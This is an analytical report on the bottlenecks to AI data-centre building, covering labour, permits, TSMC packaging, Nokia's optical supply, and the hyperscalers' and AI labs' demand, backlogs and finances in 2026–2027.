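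Builders can respond to a shortage of skilled workers in less time than an apprenticeship takes. A contractor can pay electricians to work overtime, or to move from office and housing projects to data centres. Factories can also assemble and test whole electrical rooms, which leaves less work on site. But a large campus may need thousands of workers in an area that has few, and those who come from elsewhere need somewhere to live.

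Relieving the electricity shortage would use some of this labour, because power plants and substations need electricians. So do the chip plants TSMC is building in Arizona. In the formula, labour's limit in gigawatts is therefore lower while the industry is building to relieve the other shortages. Skilled labour is a plausible second limit after accelerators, and in some towns it could well be the first.

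### Permits and local opposition

Residents can stop or delay a project at several stages. A council can refuse to rezone farmland for industry, a state agency can reject an air or water permit, and opponents can challenge an approval in court. Residents usually object to noise, water use, higher electricity bills or the loss of open land.

Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to data centres in the United States, counted $64 billion of projects that opponents had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025, of which only $18 billion was blocked outright. It counted another $98 billion blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. At Epoch AI's costs, $98 billion would pay for about 2.6 gigawatts if developers' figures include the servers, and about 8 gigawatts if they cover only construction. Either amount is large next to the nearly six gigawatts that opened worldwide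 in 2025, but delayed projects may still open, and developers may move blocked ones to another county.

Some governments have gone further and temporarily banned new data centres. St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year ban in August 2025 after residents objected to a proposed site. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed in 2022. A city's ban probably does little to slow building nationally, since developers can go elsewhere, but a ban by a state or country with a lot of land and power would matter much more.

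Governments could approve projects faster, for example by hiring more staff or setting deadlines. But unlike with chips and labour, faster building may reduce the supply of permits. Higher prices give chip manufacturers a reason to make more, whereas residents often become less willing to accept new data centres as more arrive in their county. Developers can offer tax revenue, quieter equipment or payments for grid upgrades, but more money won't always win over people who don't want the building at all.

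Doubling the pace would mean finding sites for roughly twice as many gigawatts each year. Building larger campuses would reduce the number of approvals needed, but each campus could attract more opposition. Permits are unlikely to be the next limit worldwide in 2027, because developers chose the sites for many of that year's potential openings long ago. Permits could matter more by the end of the decade, when developers have run out of sites in communities that welcome them.

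### Why the rule is less rigid in practice

The formula assumes that supplies and needs are fixed. Over a few years neither is, and the limits are softer than in the example.

Higher prices draw supply away from other uses. TSMC may raise its CoWoS prices by 20 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, a small rise compared with the roughly fourfold increase in DRAM prices. Wei has said he doesn't want to charge four or five times as much because his customers couldn't survive it. Price therefore does less to ration chips than to ration memory. TSMC largely decides how to divide its capacity among customers, and it has recently given Amazon's chip designers more of its 3-nanometre capacity.

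TSMC could move only a limited amount of production from phones to AI. In the third quarter, high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, brought in 68 per cent of its revenue and smartphones 21 per cent. If TSMC switched every phone wafer to computing and earned the same from each, computing revenue would rise by about 31 per cent. But TSMC would never drop customers like Apple entirely, and not all phone wafers use a process suitable for accelerators. It is already converting some 5-nanometre machines to make 3-nanometre wafers.

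TSMC also makes many of the extra CPUs that AI agents need, with the same advanced processes it uses for accelerators. Wei said in July that TSMC was working with customers to balance the two. If a data centre needs more CPUs for each accelerator, the same number of wafers equips fewer data centres.

Other companies can take on some of the work. The shortage is pushing orders towards other chip plants and towards packaging and testing firms, as Chen found in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (2026). AsiaAI.FYI mentions Amkor and UMC as alternatives for packaging, and Intel has its own packaging method. TSMC is also in early talks about whether it could use capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip project, but it insists on running any such plant itself.

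According to *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS* (Chen, 2026), TSMC is also speeding up work on CoPoS, which packages chips on panels instead of wafers. A rectangular panel wastes less space at the edges, which matters most for the largest packages. CoPoS won't relieve the shortage immediately, since TSMC still has to develop the method and install new machines.

More efficient chips deliver more computing per gigawatt, but the formula misses this gain because it counts only gigawatts. Such chips let a company run more AI without opening more buildings, so they would create no extra demand for transformers or cooling equipment.

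### Accelerators waiting for power

When supplies don't match, some of the plentiful input is left over. In the example, once memory and power have doubled, there is enough memory for 20 gigawatts but only enough accelerators for 13. Manufacturers could sell the remaining memory to phone and PC makers, and the grid could supply other customers. An accelerator with no powered building to go into is much harder to use for anything else.

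It is also very expensive to leave idle. If servers and network equipment last five years, a gigawatt's worth loses about $430 million in value each month. The real loss may be greater at first because newer chips arrive quickly.

The best-known case is Microsoft, one of the largest buyers of chips. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a podcast interview in late 2025 that the company had chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in. He blamed a lack of powered buildings close enough to where Microsoft needed them, not the supply of chips. He didn't say how many chips were waiting or for how long, so his remark doesn't show how much capacity Microsoft lost.

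Finished buildings can stand empty too. In November 2025, Bloomberg reported that two data centres built by Digital Realty and Stack Infrastructure in Santa Clara, California, might wait years for electricity. Together they were designed for almost 100 megawatts. Oracle may face the same problem on a larger scale at Port Washington.

TSMC tries to avoid making chips that end up in storage. Wei said in July that customers all believed their own forecasts, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", so TSMC lowers their combined forecast. It also checks the progress of data centres, including their buildings and racks. By October it had sent its own teams to inspect construction and power supply in the United States, and Wei said the cloud companies were well prepared.

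More recent evidence from Nvidia also suggests that long waits aren't the norm. Hyperscalers brought its new Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took, according to Kerravala. But customers probably prepare their best sites for the first deliveries of a new product, so later shipments could take longer. Nvidia and TSMC also have an interest in reassuring investors that their chips don't sit in warehouses.

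### How soon the pace could double

Even with unlimited memory and electricity, the evidence doesn't support a doubling in the pace of building within a year. If packaging were the next limit and each packaged wafer equipped the same number of gigawatts, growth from 130,000 to 200,000 wafers a month would allow building to rise by about 54 per cent during 2027. That would raise the pace from 8–11 gigawatts in 2026 to roughly 12–17 gigawatts a year. The pace would not double, to 16–22 gigawatts, until packaging reached 260,000 wafers a month in 2028. Other packaging firms or a stock of unused chips could bring that date forward, while a shortage of electricians could delay it.

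Much of this growth would happen anyway, because memory and electricity supplies are growing too. TrendForce expects the supply of server DRAM and HBM to rise by 27 per cent in 2027. If memory and packaging limit building equally today, and servers keep needing the same amount of memory, the pace of building would rise by 27 per cent with memory still scarce and by 54 per cent with plenty of it. Removing the memory shortage would therefore make building in 2027 about 21 per cent faster than it would otherwise be (1.54 ÷ 1.27), if electricity were plentiful in both cases.

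Building at twice the planned pace would require many chip and packaging plants beyond those that TSMC has announced. In October 2026 TSMC announced one of its quickest additions, the extra 3-nanometre plant in Tainan, which should start volume production 15 to 20 months later, in the first half of 2028. Packaging plants need about three years to reach full output, so the full effect of another expansion ordered now would probably come around 2030.

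## Is Nokia itself short of supply?

Nokia can't make enough of its newest optical equipment to meet demand. Hotard told analysts in July 2026 that with more supply "we'd probably generate more revenue", according to Nokia's *Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). By 22 October demand exceeded supply in both optical networks and IP networks, the business that sells routers and switches. Nokia still expects the two businesses together to grow by only 25 to 30 per cent in 2027, well short of doubling.

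### What Nokia sells to data centres

Nokia's strongest products for data centres are optical links between sites. It expanded this business in February 2025 by buying Infinera, an optical equipment maker in San Jose, California. Hotard distinguishes two uses for the links. Data centre interconnect carries data over long distances, for example when a user's question goes to a server in another state. Scale-across joins the accelerators in neighbouring data centres so they can work on the same task, such as training one model.

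Scale-across needs very fast links. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, is 16,000 gigabits of data. If two sites have to exchange that much to keep their copies of the model synchronized, one link running at 800 gigabits per second takes 20 seconds. Many of the accelerators may sit idle during that time. A hundred such links cut the wait to a fifth of a second.

Light fades as it travels through glass, so a long link also needs amplifiers, typically every 80 to 100 kilometres. In the second quarter Nokia won its first major customer for an amplifier that serves several fibres at once.

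Nokia also sells pluggable optical modules, which are about as long as a finger and slot into a switch or router, where they turn electrical signals into light and back. Ojanperä reports that Nokia has 29 design wins for its 800-gigabit modules, meaning that customers have chosen them for a network or product. Design wins usually lead to orders, but the first orders can be small.

Nokia's sales of routers and switches are growing faster than its optical sales, from a smaller base. *Nokia Q3 2026 Revenue Rises 10% to €5.15 Billion* (Baburajan K, 2026) reports that IP Networks' sales rose 45 per cent in the third quarter to €839 million, while Optical Networks' sales rose 19 per cent to €933 million. Hotard said in July that Nokia was only starting to sell switches for the network that connects accelerators to each other.

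### How a laser chip turns data into light

When a current passes through certain semiconductors, electrons drop to a lower energy level and give off the difference as light. Silicon mostly produces heat instead, but indium phosphide and the alloys that manufacturers grow on it emit light well, at the infrared wavelengths that glass fibre absorbs least. In a laser, mirrors or a fine grating send some of the light back through the material, where it makes more electrons give off identical light, producing a steady beam of almost a single wavelength.

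The steady beam carries no data until it passes through a modulator, often on the same chip. A voltage changes how the modulator absorbs or delays light, so an electrical signal can alter the beam. In the simplest links, bright means one and dim means zero.

Longer links use coherent transmission, which varies both the strength of the light and the timing of its waves, in two directions of vibration at once. A common version encodes four bits in each direction, so each change of the light carries eight bits. To send 800 gigabits per second, the modulator must change the light 100 billion times a second, and somewhat more often when the module adds bits for correcting errors.

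At the far end, detectors turn the light back into a current, and a digital signal processor recovers the original bits. The fastest of these silicon chips need advanced manufacturing processes, so optical equipment makers compete with accelerator designers for some of the same scarce factory capacity.

Indium phosphide chips are hard to make in volume, partly because the crystal is brittle and manufacturers use small wafers. Nokia is buying a factory in Arizona with a line for six-inch wafers, which have only a quarter the area of the silicon wafers TSMC uses. A machine grows the laser's layers, some a few nanometres thick, by passing hot gases over the wafer. A slight error in thickness or composition gives the laser the wrong wavelength, and a fault in the crystal can make the laser fail early.

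Once a wafer is finished, the manufacturer cuts it up, tests the chips and aligns each one with its fibre, often to within about a thousandth of a millimetre. More wafers are of little use without more capacity for these steps, which is why Nokia is also expanding advanced testing and packaging tenfold at a site in Pennsylvania. That work was due to start in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Nokia bets on AI supercycle as demand drives strong second quarter*.

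### Orders and sales

AI and cloud customers are still a small part of Nokia's business. They bought €446 million of its products in the second quarter, about 9 per cent of the €4.82 billion total in its half-year report (Nokia, 2026). In the third quarter they bought €631 million, or 12 per cent of the total. Their third-quarter purchases were 123 per cent higher than a year earlier at constant exchange rates, and 126 per cent higher in euros.

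Orders have been much larger than sales. The first-quarter figures below are approximate because the sales figure is Nokia's nine-month total minus the later quarters, and the order figure comes from an analyst's question on the July call.

| Quarter of 2026 | Sales to AI and cloud customers | New orders from them | Orders ÷ sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | €348 million | €1.0 billion | 2.9 |
| Second | €446 million | €2.8 billion | 6.3 |
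| Third | €631 million | €1.5 billion | 2.4 |

Over the nine months, orders exceeded sales by about €3.9 billion. At the third quarter's rate of sales, Nokia would need about a year and a half to deliver that much.

Orders are uneven because a few large companies place most of them, and one contract can cover several years. Hotard told analysts not to expect €2.8 billion in orders every quarter. He said several customers had ordered unusually far ahead to secure supply, and only about half of the total would become sales within 12 months. Nokia's traditional customers, the telephone companies, typically ordered no more than a year ahead.

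Orders can jump simply because customers start ordering further ahead. Suppose a customer needs 100 links a year and has always ordered one year ahead. If it switches to ordering two years ahead, it orders 200 links in the year of the change and 100 a year after that, although it uses as many links as before. Double ordering could also inflate the figures, but Hotard thinks his customers have little reason to do it.

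Longer orders don't explain everything, though. Half of the second-quarter orders, about €1.4 billion, were due within 12 months, and that half alone was three times the quarter's sales.

The ratio of orders to sales shows little sign of having risen over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Orders grew 118 per cent, which puts the previous year's figure at about €690 million, or 2.5 times sales. In the third quarter of 2026 the ratio was 2.4. Nokia has more than doubled its deliveries, but they still lag orders by about the same proportion.

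### What the forecast for 2027 implies

In its third-quarter report, Nokia (2026) forecast that combined sales in Optical Networks and IP Networks would grow by 25 to 30 per cent in 2027. These sales grew by about 30 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, so Nokia expects growth to stay about the same or slow slightly. At the forecast rate, sales would double in about three years.

Sales to AI and cloud customers should grow faster than that. They made up about 36 per cent of the two businesses' combined sales in the third quarter, if nearly all of them fell within those businesses. If other customers buy 4 per cent more in 2027, in line with the growth in Nokia's telecom sales in the second quarter, sales to AI and cloud customers would have to rise by 63 to 77 per cent to meet the forecast. The required rise could be somewhat higher, because these customers had a smaller share of sales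 earlier in 2026.

Nokia apparently expects growth in its AI and cloud sales to slow from 123 per cent, even though it can't meet demand now. The most likely reason is limited supply. Hotard said in July that Nokia's forecast at the time included only demand for which it could see the supply, and that it assumed no disruptions. If Nokia prepared its 2027 forecast of 25 to 30 per cent in the same way, that figure is closer to an estimate of what it can ship than of what customers want.

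Even so, Nokia may not be the bottleneck for data centres in 2027. Its AI and cloud sales would grow faster than TSMC's packaging capacity, which should rise by about 54 per cent. The comparison is loose because some of Nokia's growth may come from higher prices or from customers switching from other suppliers.

### What limits Nokia's output

Nokia's new indium phosphide factory in San Jose was processing test wafers in July. According to Ojanperä, it was due to start running around the clock by the end of October. Output should increase during 2027.

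The next large increase will take longer. Nokia agreed to buy the Arizona factory from the Dutch chipmaker NXP, which opened it in 2020 to make radio chips and planned to close it in 2027. Nokia will lease part of the site from early 2027, convert it to indium phosphide production and complete the purchase in the first quarter of 2029, according to Semiconductor Today's *Nokia acquires NXP’s fab in Chandler, Arizona*.

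Hotard told analysts that the factory would come online in 2029 at the earliest, and he is unlikely to have understated its progress to investors. A Chinese report carried by 凤凰网 says that volume production will begin in early 2027, but it probably mistook the start of the lease for the start of production.

Nokia is also buying more of the machines that grow the laser layers. The German manufacturer Aixtron will deliver several throughout 2027, according to Semiconductor Today's *Aixtron and Nokia expand collaboration to scale InP photonics for AI infrastructure*. Nokia will still need blank wafers for these machines, and when an analyst asked in July whether it could get enough wafers, Hotard talked mostly about factory dates and called indium phosphide capacity a problem for the whole industry to solve.

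Even with more laser chips, Nokia could be held back by shortages of other parts. In July, Hotard called memory Nokia's most significant supply risk, and in October semiconductor supply was still limiting growth, Ojanperä reports. Nokia has responded by securing supplies early, simplifying its designs and passing higher costs on to customers. It has also asked telephone companies to plan their purchases further ahead.

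The server shortage has even reduced Nokia's own sales. Its Core Software business sells programs that run telephone companies' networks, and customers need servers to run them. The business's revenue fell 13 per cent in the third quarter, or about €78 million, to €519 million. Baburajan K attributes the fall partly to weak demand for some applications and partly to a shortage of server infrastructure. The amount is small, but it suggests that smaller buyers are having trouble getting servers while the big cloud companies get theirs.

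When Hotard said in October that memory was in short supply, he was describing a shortage that also affected Nokia as a buyer. He is therefore a more reliable source on memory than on energy, where he depends more on what customers tell him.

Judging by profits, Nokia's shortage looks much milder than the one in memory chips. Memory prices roughly quadrupled in a year, and Samsung made a record profit. Nokia's comparable gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products, was 44.6 per cent in the third quarter, close to the previous year's level. Long contracts may keep Nokia from raising prices quickly, and higher component costs may offset some of the increases it does make. But if customers were desperate for its equipment, its margin would probably have risen more clearly.

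### Lumentum and Coherent

Nokia makes indium phosphide chips for its own equipment. The two largest makers, the American companies Lumentum and Coherent, also sell optical components to other companies. Lumentum's chief executive, Michael Hurlston, has said the indium phosphide shortage will be far worse than past memory chip shortages, because Nvidia and the cloud companies buy parts in the hundreds of millions. The report in 凤凰网 puts demand at more than twice the industry's capacity.

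Both claims need some caution, because Hurlston benefits if customers fear a shortage and the estimate of demand has no named source. The estimate might also include orders for later years, which would make the present gap smaller. If it is right, though, optical parts could be among the next limits on data centre building, alongside accelerators. Most links between racks in a large AI data centre are optical, and those links all need lasers. Yu (2026), in *Nokia's NXP Arizona fab buy signals AI optical bottleneck shifting upstream*, likewise sees Nokia's purchase as a sign that the race for AI infrastructure has spread from processors and memory to optical components.

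Nvidia's behaviour is better evidence of a shortage than a seller's words, because Nvidia is a buyer and has no obvious reason to exaggerate. In March 2026 it invested $2 billion each in Lumentum and Coherent to secure long-term supplies. Still, $4 billion is less than four days of its recent data centre revenue, so Nvidia might spend that much just to guard against a small risk.

Nokia's own factories give it more control over its supply of laser chips than rivals that have to buy them, but don't help with the supply of memory or the silicon processors in its modules. Hotard said in July that component suppliers and some of Nokia's competitors faced the same constraints, so a customer who can't get enough equipment from Nokia may not find it elsewhere.

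### How much Hotard's word is worth

Hotard now sees some orders that cover more than a year of deliveries, and he asks customers for firm commitments in return for long-term supply. He is therefore well placed to know that several large companies want more network equipment than they can get.

But Hotard sees only a small and rather unusual part of the industry. At the third quarter's rate, Nokia sells AI and cloud customers about €2.5 billion of equipment a year, or $2.8 billion at the exchange rate in Xinhua's *Nokia's Q3 sales rise 10 pct amid strong AI infrastructure demand* (2026). That is equivalent to less than half a per cent of what four hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026. He said in July that Nokia's customers for routers and switches were fairly concentrated, so a couple of new contracts could raise its sales sharply even if the industry built no faster.

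Nokia's sales to AI and cloud customers are growing faster than the hyperscalers' spending, which should rise by about 80 per cent in 2026. Nokia may be winning business from rivals, or its customers may be spending a larger share of their budgets on networks. Either way, its growth rate overstates how quickly data centre building is speeding up.

Nokia's new factories will take years to pay for themselves, which gives Hotard another reason to persuade investors that demand will last. He therefore has a reason to be optimistic about 2029, when the Arizona factory might open. He has less room to exaggerate next year's sales, because investors will be able to check the 2027 forecast against Nokia's results.

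He has also said things that don't help his case, playing down the second quarter's record orders and telling analysts that Nokia's forecast carried some supply risk. Investors weren't overly enthusiastic in October either, when Nokia's shares fell about 3 per cent on the day of its third-quarter results. The Finnish newspaper Kauppalehti attributed the fall partly to disappointing cash flow, according to Xinhua.

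Nokia's investments are stronger evidence of what Hotard believes than his remarks. If he privately expected the boom to end in 2027, he would have little reason to buy a factory that won't produce anything until 2029. He could still be wrong about demand, and Nokia is limiting its early risk by leasing only part of the site at first.

His interest in the energy shortage is less obvious. A company that wants 900 megawatts but can get only 300 in any one place has to build three data centres instead of one. Linking every pair directly takes three routes, and with six sites of 150 megawatts it would take 15. Ojanperä reports that computing is spreading over more and more data centres, which is increasing demand for Nokia's networks. Scarce power is probably one of the causes of this spread, along with the need to serve users in different regions.

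If electricity became plentiful, Nokia's customers would build more data centre capacity, but they could also put more of it on a single campus and need fewer long links per gigawatt, so Nokia could gain or lose overall. Hotard therefore doesn't have a strong commercial reason to blame energy for the slow pace of building, which makes his claims about the shortage more believable.

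## Would customers build twice as much if they could?

The largest customers would build more. In October 2026 Amazon and Microsoft both said that demand for their cloud services exceeded supply, and the AI developer Anthropic was paying extra to get computing power sooner. These customers would be less likely to build twice as much, because at 2026 prices that would cost far more than they earn. Cheaper memory would make doubling much more feasible.

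### What the hyperscalers say

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said that capacity at AWS, the company's cloud business, is booked for 2026 and most of 2027 (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon earnings preview*). He said on the October results call that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers took the capacity almost as fast (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). That is about 2.25 million chips a year.

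AWS's sales grew 39.3 per cent in the third quarter, according to Amazon (2026), and Jassy expects growth of more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028, which would double sales in about two years. Like Nokia's forecast, his may reflect what the company can supply more than what customers want.

Amazon also expects its capital spending to rise "significantly" in 2027, 华尔街见闻 reports, but that needn't mean building faster than it does now. It spent $75.9 billion in the third quarter, and four quarters at that rate would total $304 billion, 38 per cent more than its budget for 2026.

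Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that customers still wanted more than the company could supply, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026), a Chinese report on its results. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) notes that Microsoft had forecast capital spending of more than $50 billion for the quarter but spent $45.2 billion. Hood explained that some computing power from outside suppliers would arrive later than planned. This supports Hotard better than a general remark about demand would, because Microsoft meant to spend more and couldn't. But the shortfall was about a tenth of the forecast, far less than half.

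Executives like to tell investors that only supply is holding back their sales, so these statements need checking. Microsoft's record is fairly good. *Microsoft Q1 FY’26 earnings* (Foley, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the company expected its capacity shortage to last until at least June 2026. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that the shortage outlasted that date, even though Microsoft added a gigawatt in the second quarter of 2026 alone and doubled its capacity in two years. Demand must have grown at least as fast as the company expected.

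Alphabet and Meta are also spending heavily. Alphabet bought more than $51 billion of property and equipment in the third quarter. Meta builds mostly for its own apps and AI models, so it has few customer contracts to confirm how much capacity it needs.

### Contracted but undelivered sales

AWS had an order backlog of $578 billion at the end of September, at least twice as much as a year earlier and equal to about three years of sales at the current rate. Microsoft had $677 billion of contracted but undelivered commercial sales, up 73 per cent, according to its *FY27 Q1* results. Microsoft's figure also covers software subscriptions such as Microsoft 365, so only part of it requires new data centres.

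A contract is stronger evidence of demand than a forecast because the customer has promised to pay. But a backlog can grow much faster than yearly sales if customers sign longer contracts. Anthropic has promised Microsoft at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026). Spread evenly, that is about $7 billion a year.

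New contracts also arrive unevenly. Microsoft's commercial bookings, the value of the contracts it signed during the quarter, fell by 12 per cent from a year earlier. 格隆汇 attributes the fall to one very large order in the earlier quarter for Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. The fall is poor evidence of weaker demand, but it shows how much a single customer can affect bookings.

### How much of the demand comes from OpenAI and Anthropic

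Two AI developers account for a large share of the backlogs. In January 2026 Microsoft said that OpenAI made up about 45 per cent of its $625 billion in contracted sales. In September 2025 Oracle appeared to depend on OpenAI even more. It reported a backlog of $455 billion that month, and The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power from it.

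Anthropic has promised at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. Its first prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, lists a $114.5 billion commitment to Google's cloud. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion. If the total includes the full value of the SpaceX deals, about $110 billion is left for Amazon, almost a fifth of AWS's backlog. OpenAI is also a large AWS customer, with a $38 billion contract from November 2025.

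OpenAI has depended heavily on investors' money. Its 2025 accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron made public, showed revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, so OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers.

OpenAI has since become a much bigger customer of Microsoft. It paid $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), a German report that is not the strongest source because it was written with AI assistance. If the figure is right and all the money was for cloud services, OpenAI provided 30 per cent of Azure's revenue.

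Anthropic's finances are healthier. Its operations generated $3.93 billion in net cash in the first half of 2026. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. But Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts its commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

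Some of these contracts run for 20 years. If the payments were spread evenly over that time, Anthropic would owe about $45 billion a year, less than its annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. If it had to pay everything within seven years, it would owe $128 billion a year, almost twice that revenue. The schedule is probably somewhere between the two, with higher payments in the earlier years.

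Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic's customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future services in June. Anthropic had committed at least 44 times as much to cloud companies. Businesses that pay for what they use provide about 80 per cent of its revenue, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. So the part of the hyperscalers' backlogs that comes from Anthropic depends largely on the company's forecast of what its own customers will want.

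Anthropic's suppliers also help to fund it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in the company, and they also buy its models and compete with it. Forlini lists $42 billion of potential financing from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. A supplier that lends a customer the money for an order takes on much of the risk that the customer's business won't grow as planned.

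There is still real demand. Anthropic's revenue from customers was twelve times as high in the third quarter as a year earlier. But the backlogs of several hyperscalers could shrink at the same time if one or two AI developers struggled to raise money.

### The price of renting accelerators

Rents show what customers will pay to get accelerators now. An old accelerator should normally become cheaper to rent each year, because newer ones do more for the same money. If new accelerators gave customers 40 per cent more calculations per dollar every year, the rent for an old one would have to fall by about 29 per cent a year to stay competitive (1 ÷ 1.4 = 0.71). If the rent stays the same or rises, customers probably can't get enough of the new accelerators.

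After the first rush, the rent for an Nvidia H100 fell from as much as $8 an hour in 2023 to about $2 from the cheaper providers by late 2024. In January 2026 Amazon raised the price of reserving a server with eight H200s, a slightly newer chip, from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour in most regions. That was an increase of 15 per cent for hardware that was already more than a year old.

More recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing power in the third quarter, almost as much as the $5.6 billion it spent on all computing in the second. Its prospectus says that short-term capacity "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. The expense helped turn an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. If short-term capacity cost 13 per cent more, the extra cost would equal the loss.

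Anthropic evidently wanted the computing power enough to give up profit for it. That is stronger evidence of demand than a cloud company's claims, because Anthropic spent money. Still, long contracts are usually cheaper even without a shortage, because they guarantee the chip owner an income. Rents can also rise without any change in demand, because memory has made new servers more expensive, so owners of old ones can charge more.

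A high rent doesn't show that cloud companies could rent out twice the capacity at the same price. Suppose they had to cut rents by 30 per cent to fill twice as many data centres. Their rental income would rise by 40 per cent (2 × 0.7 = 1.4), but they would have twice as many accelerators to pay for. Hotard's customers would therefore have to consider what rents they could charge after doubling their capacity, which would probably be lower than in 2026.

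### Double ordering

During a shortage, suppliers often give each customer only part of what it ordered, so customers have a reason to ask for more than they need. This is double ordering. A buyer that needs 100 units and expects to receive half of what it orders will order 200. In general:

order = units needed ÷ share of the order the buyer expects to receive

The buyer in this example uses 100 units in every period.

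| Situation | Share it expects to receive | Spare stock | New order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal supply | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| Shortage | 50% | 0 | 200 |
| Worse shortage | 40% | 0 | 250 |
| Supply recovers | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| Supply recovers and the buyer has spare stock | 100% | 50 | 50 |

When supply recovers from the worse shortage, orders fall by 60 per cent, or by 80 per cent if the buyer uses up its spare stock first. The buyer still needs 100 units, but a supplier that built a factory to make 250 is in serious trouble.

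Double ordering can also lead buyers to inflate their orders further. Suppose ten buyers need 100 units each and the supplier can make 800, so each buyer gets 80. Next time they all order 125, hoping to receive 80 per cent of that, or 100 units. The supplier now has orders for 1,250 units and can fill only 64 per cent of them, so each buyer gets 80 again. They respond by ordering 156. The order book keeps growing, though the real shortage is still 200 units.

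When the telecoms boom ended in 2001, Cisco, which makes network equipment as Nokia does, wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory. Some of its customers, trying to secure scarce parts, had ordered more than they needed, and those orders disappeared.

Double ordering is a bigger risk for memory and network equipment than for cloud services. Buyers can often delay or cancel an order for parts, but a company has little reason to order twice the computing power it needs if it must pay for all of it. According to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), Anthropic can't cancel about 70 per cent, by value, of a $630 billion group of its computing deals. It might be able to cancel the remaining $190 billion, roughly.

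Demand can still be counted twice even if nobody inflates an order. If Amazon and Google both expect to win the same customer's business, each may order chips for it. Demand backed by firm orders can also appear in several companies' backlogs, as when Anthropic's contract with Microsoft leads Microsoft to order network equipment from Nokia. Strong backlogs at all these companies are therefore weaker evidence of demand than they seem, because they partly record the same demand at different stages.

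### Could the buyers pay for twice as much?

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus what it spends on property and equipment. Amazon's was minus $42.4 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $14.8 billion a year earlier. Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026) reports that its operations brought in $168.3 billion, so it must have spent about $211 billion on property and equipment. If three-quarters of that went on data centres, building twice as many at the same prices would have taken free cash flow to about minus $200 billion.

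Microsoft is in a better position. It paid $10.2 billion to shareholders in the third quarter through dividends and share purchases, and Hood said in July that she expected free cash flow to stay positive in the financial year to June 2027. But even Microsoft would struggle to double its quarterly capital spending to $90.4 billion, almost as much as its revenue of $92.3 billion.

D'Innocenzio reports that Alphabet used up more cash in the third quarter. Herrera writes that Meta's cash on hand had turned negative, presumably meaning its free cash flow. So three of the four largest builders were already spending more than they took in.

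But building twice as much wouldn't necessarily cost twice as much. Hotard was imagining a world with plenty of memory, where memory would be cheaper. The table starts from the four companies' plans for up to $740 billion of capital spending in 2026. It treats all of this as data centre spending and uses TrendForce's estimate that memory makes up 47 per cent of the total.

| Price of memory | Cost of building twice as much | Extra spending a year |
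|---|---|---|
| Same as in 2026 | $1,480 billion | $740 billion |
| Half | $1,132 billion | $392 billion |
| A quarter | $958 billion | $218 billion |

If memory cost a quarter as much, the companies could build twice as much for about 30 per cent more money, or $218 billion. They could probably find that by borrowing and by paying less to shareholders. Building twice as much at current memory prices would take an extra $740 billion, which looks out of reach. That is about six times the $121 billion of bonds that the large cloud companies issued in 2025, by Bank of America's count. Even if borrowing has risen a lot since then, lenders would surely demand higher interest rates well before it reached that level.

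Memory prices are unlikely to fall by three-quarters before new factories open, and a fall that large might take a glut. Accelerators, transformers and electricians could also become more expensive if everyone tried to build twice as much at once. The middle row is probably a better guess for the first few years of plentiful memory. Spending $392 billion a year would be difficult but perhaps not impossible for companies this profitable.

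Shareholders might object before lenders did. Amazon's shares fell 7 per cent in after-hours trading following its October results, and Alphabet's fell sharply after its own. AI spending was a prominent complaint among investors, though they had others, including Amazon's weak sales forecast. Microsoft's shares rose after it reported faster cloud growth and lower spending than analysts had predicted.

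Jassy seems unmoved by such worries. He told investors that Amazon could afford its programme and called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity, 华尔街见闻 reports. Other builders have less capacity to finance construction. Oracle's credit rating is only BBB-, and smaller cloud companies mostly depend on loans, so if building doubled, the hyperscalers would have to pay for most of the increase themselves.

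### Three years without a new frontier model

Hotard makes a good case that there would still be plenty of progress to make if no new frontier model came out for three years, because many people haven't started using the existing ones.

Microsoft reported in July that its AI assistant, Copilot, had 30 million paid users, up from 20 million a quarter earlier. Microsoft 365, the office software that Copilot works with, had more than 450 million paid business seats at the start of 2026. If nearly all of Copilot's paid users are office workers, fewer than 7 per cent of those seats have it. Some of the other workers will never need it, but Copilot has room to grow.

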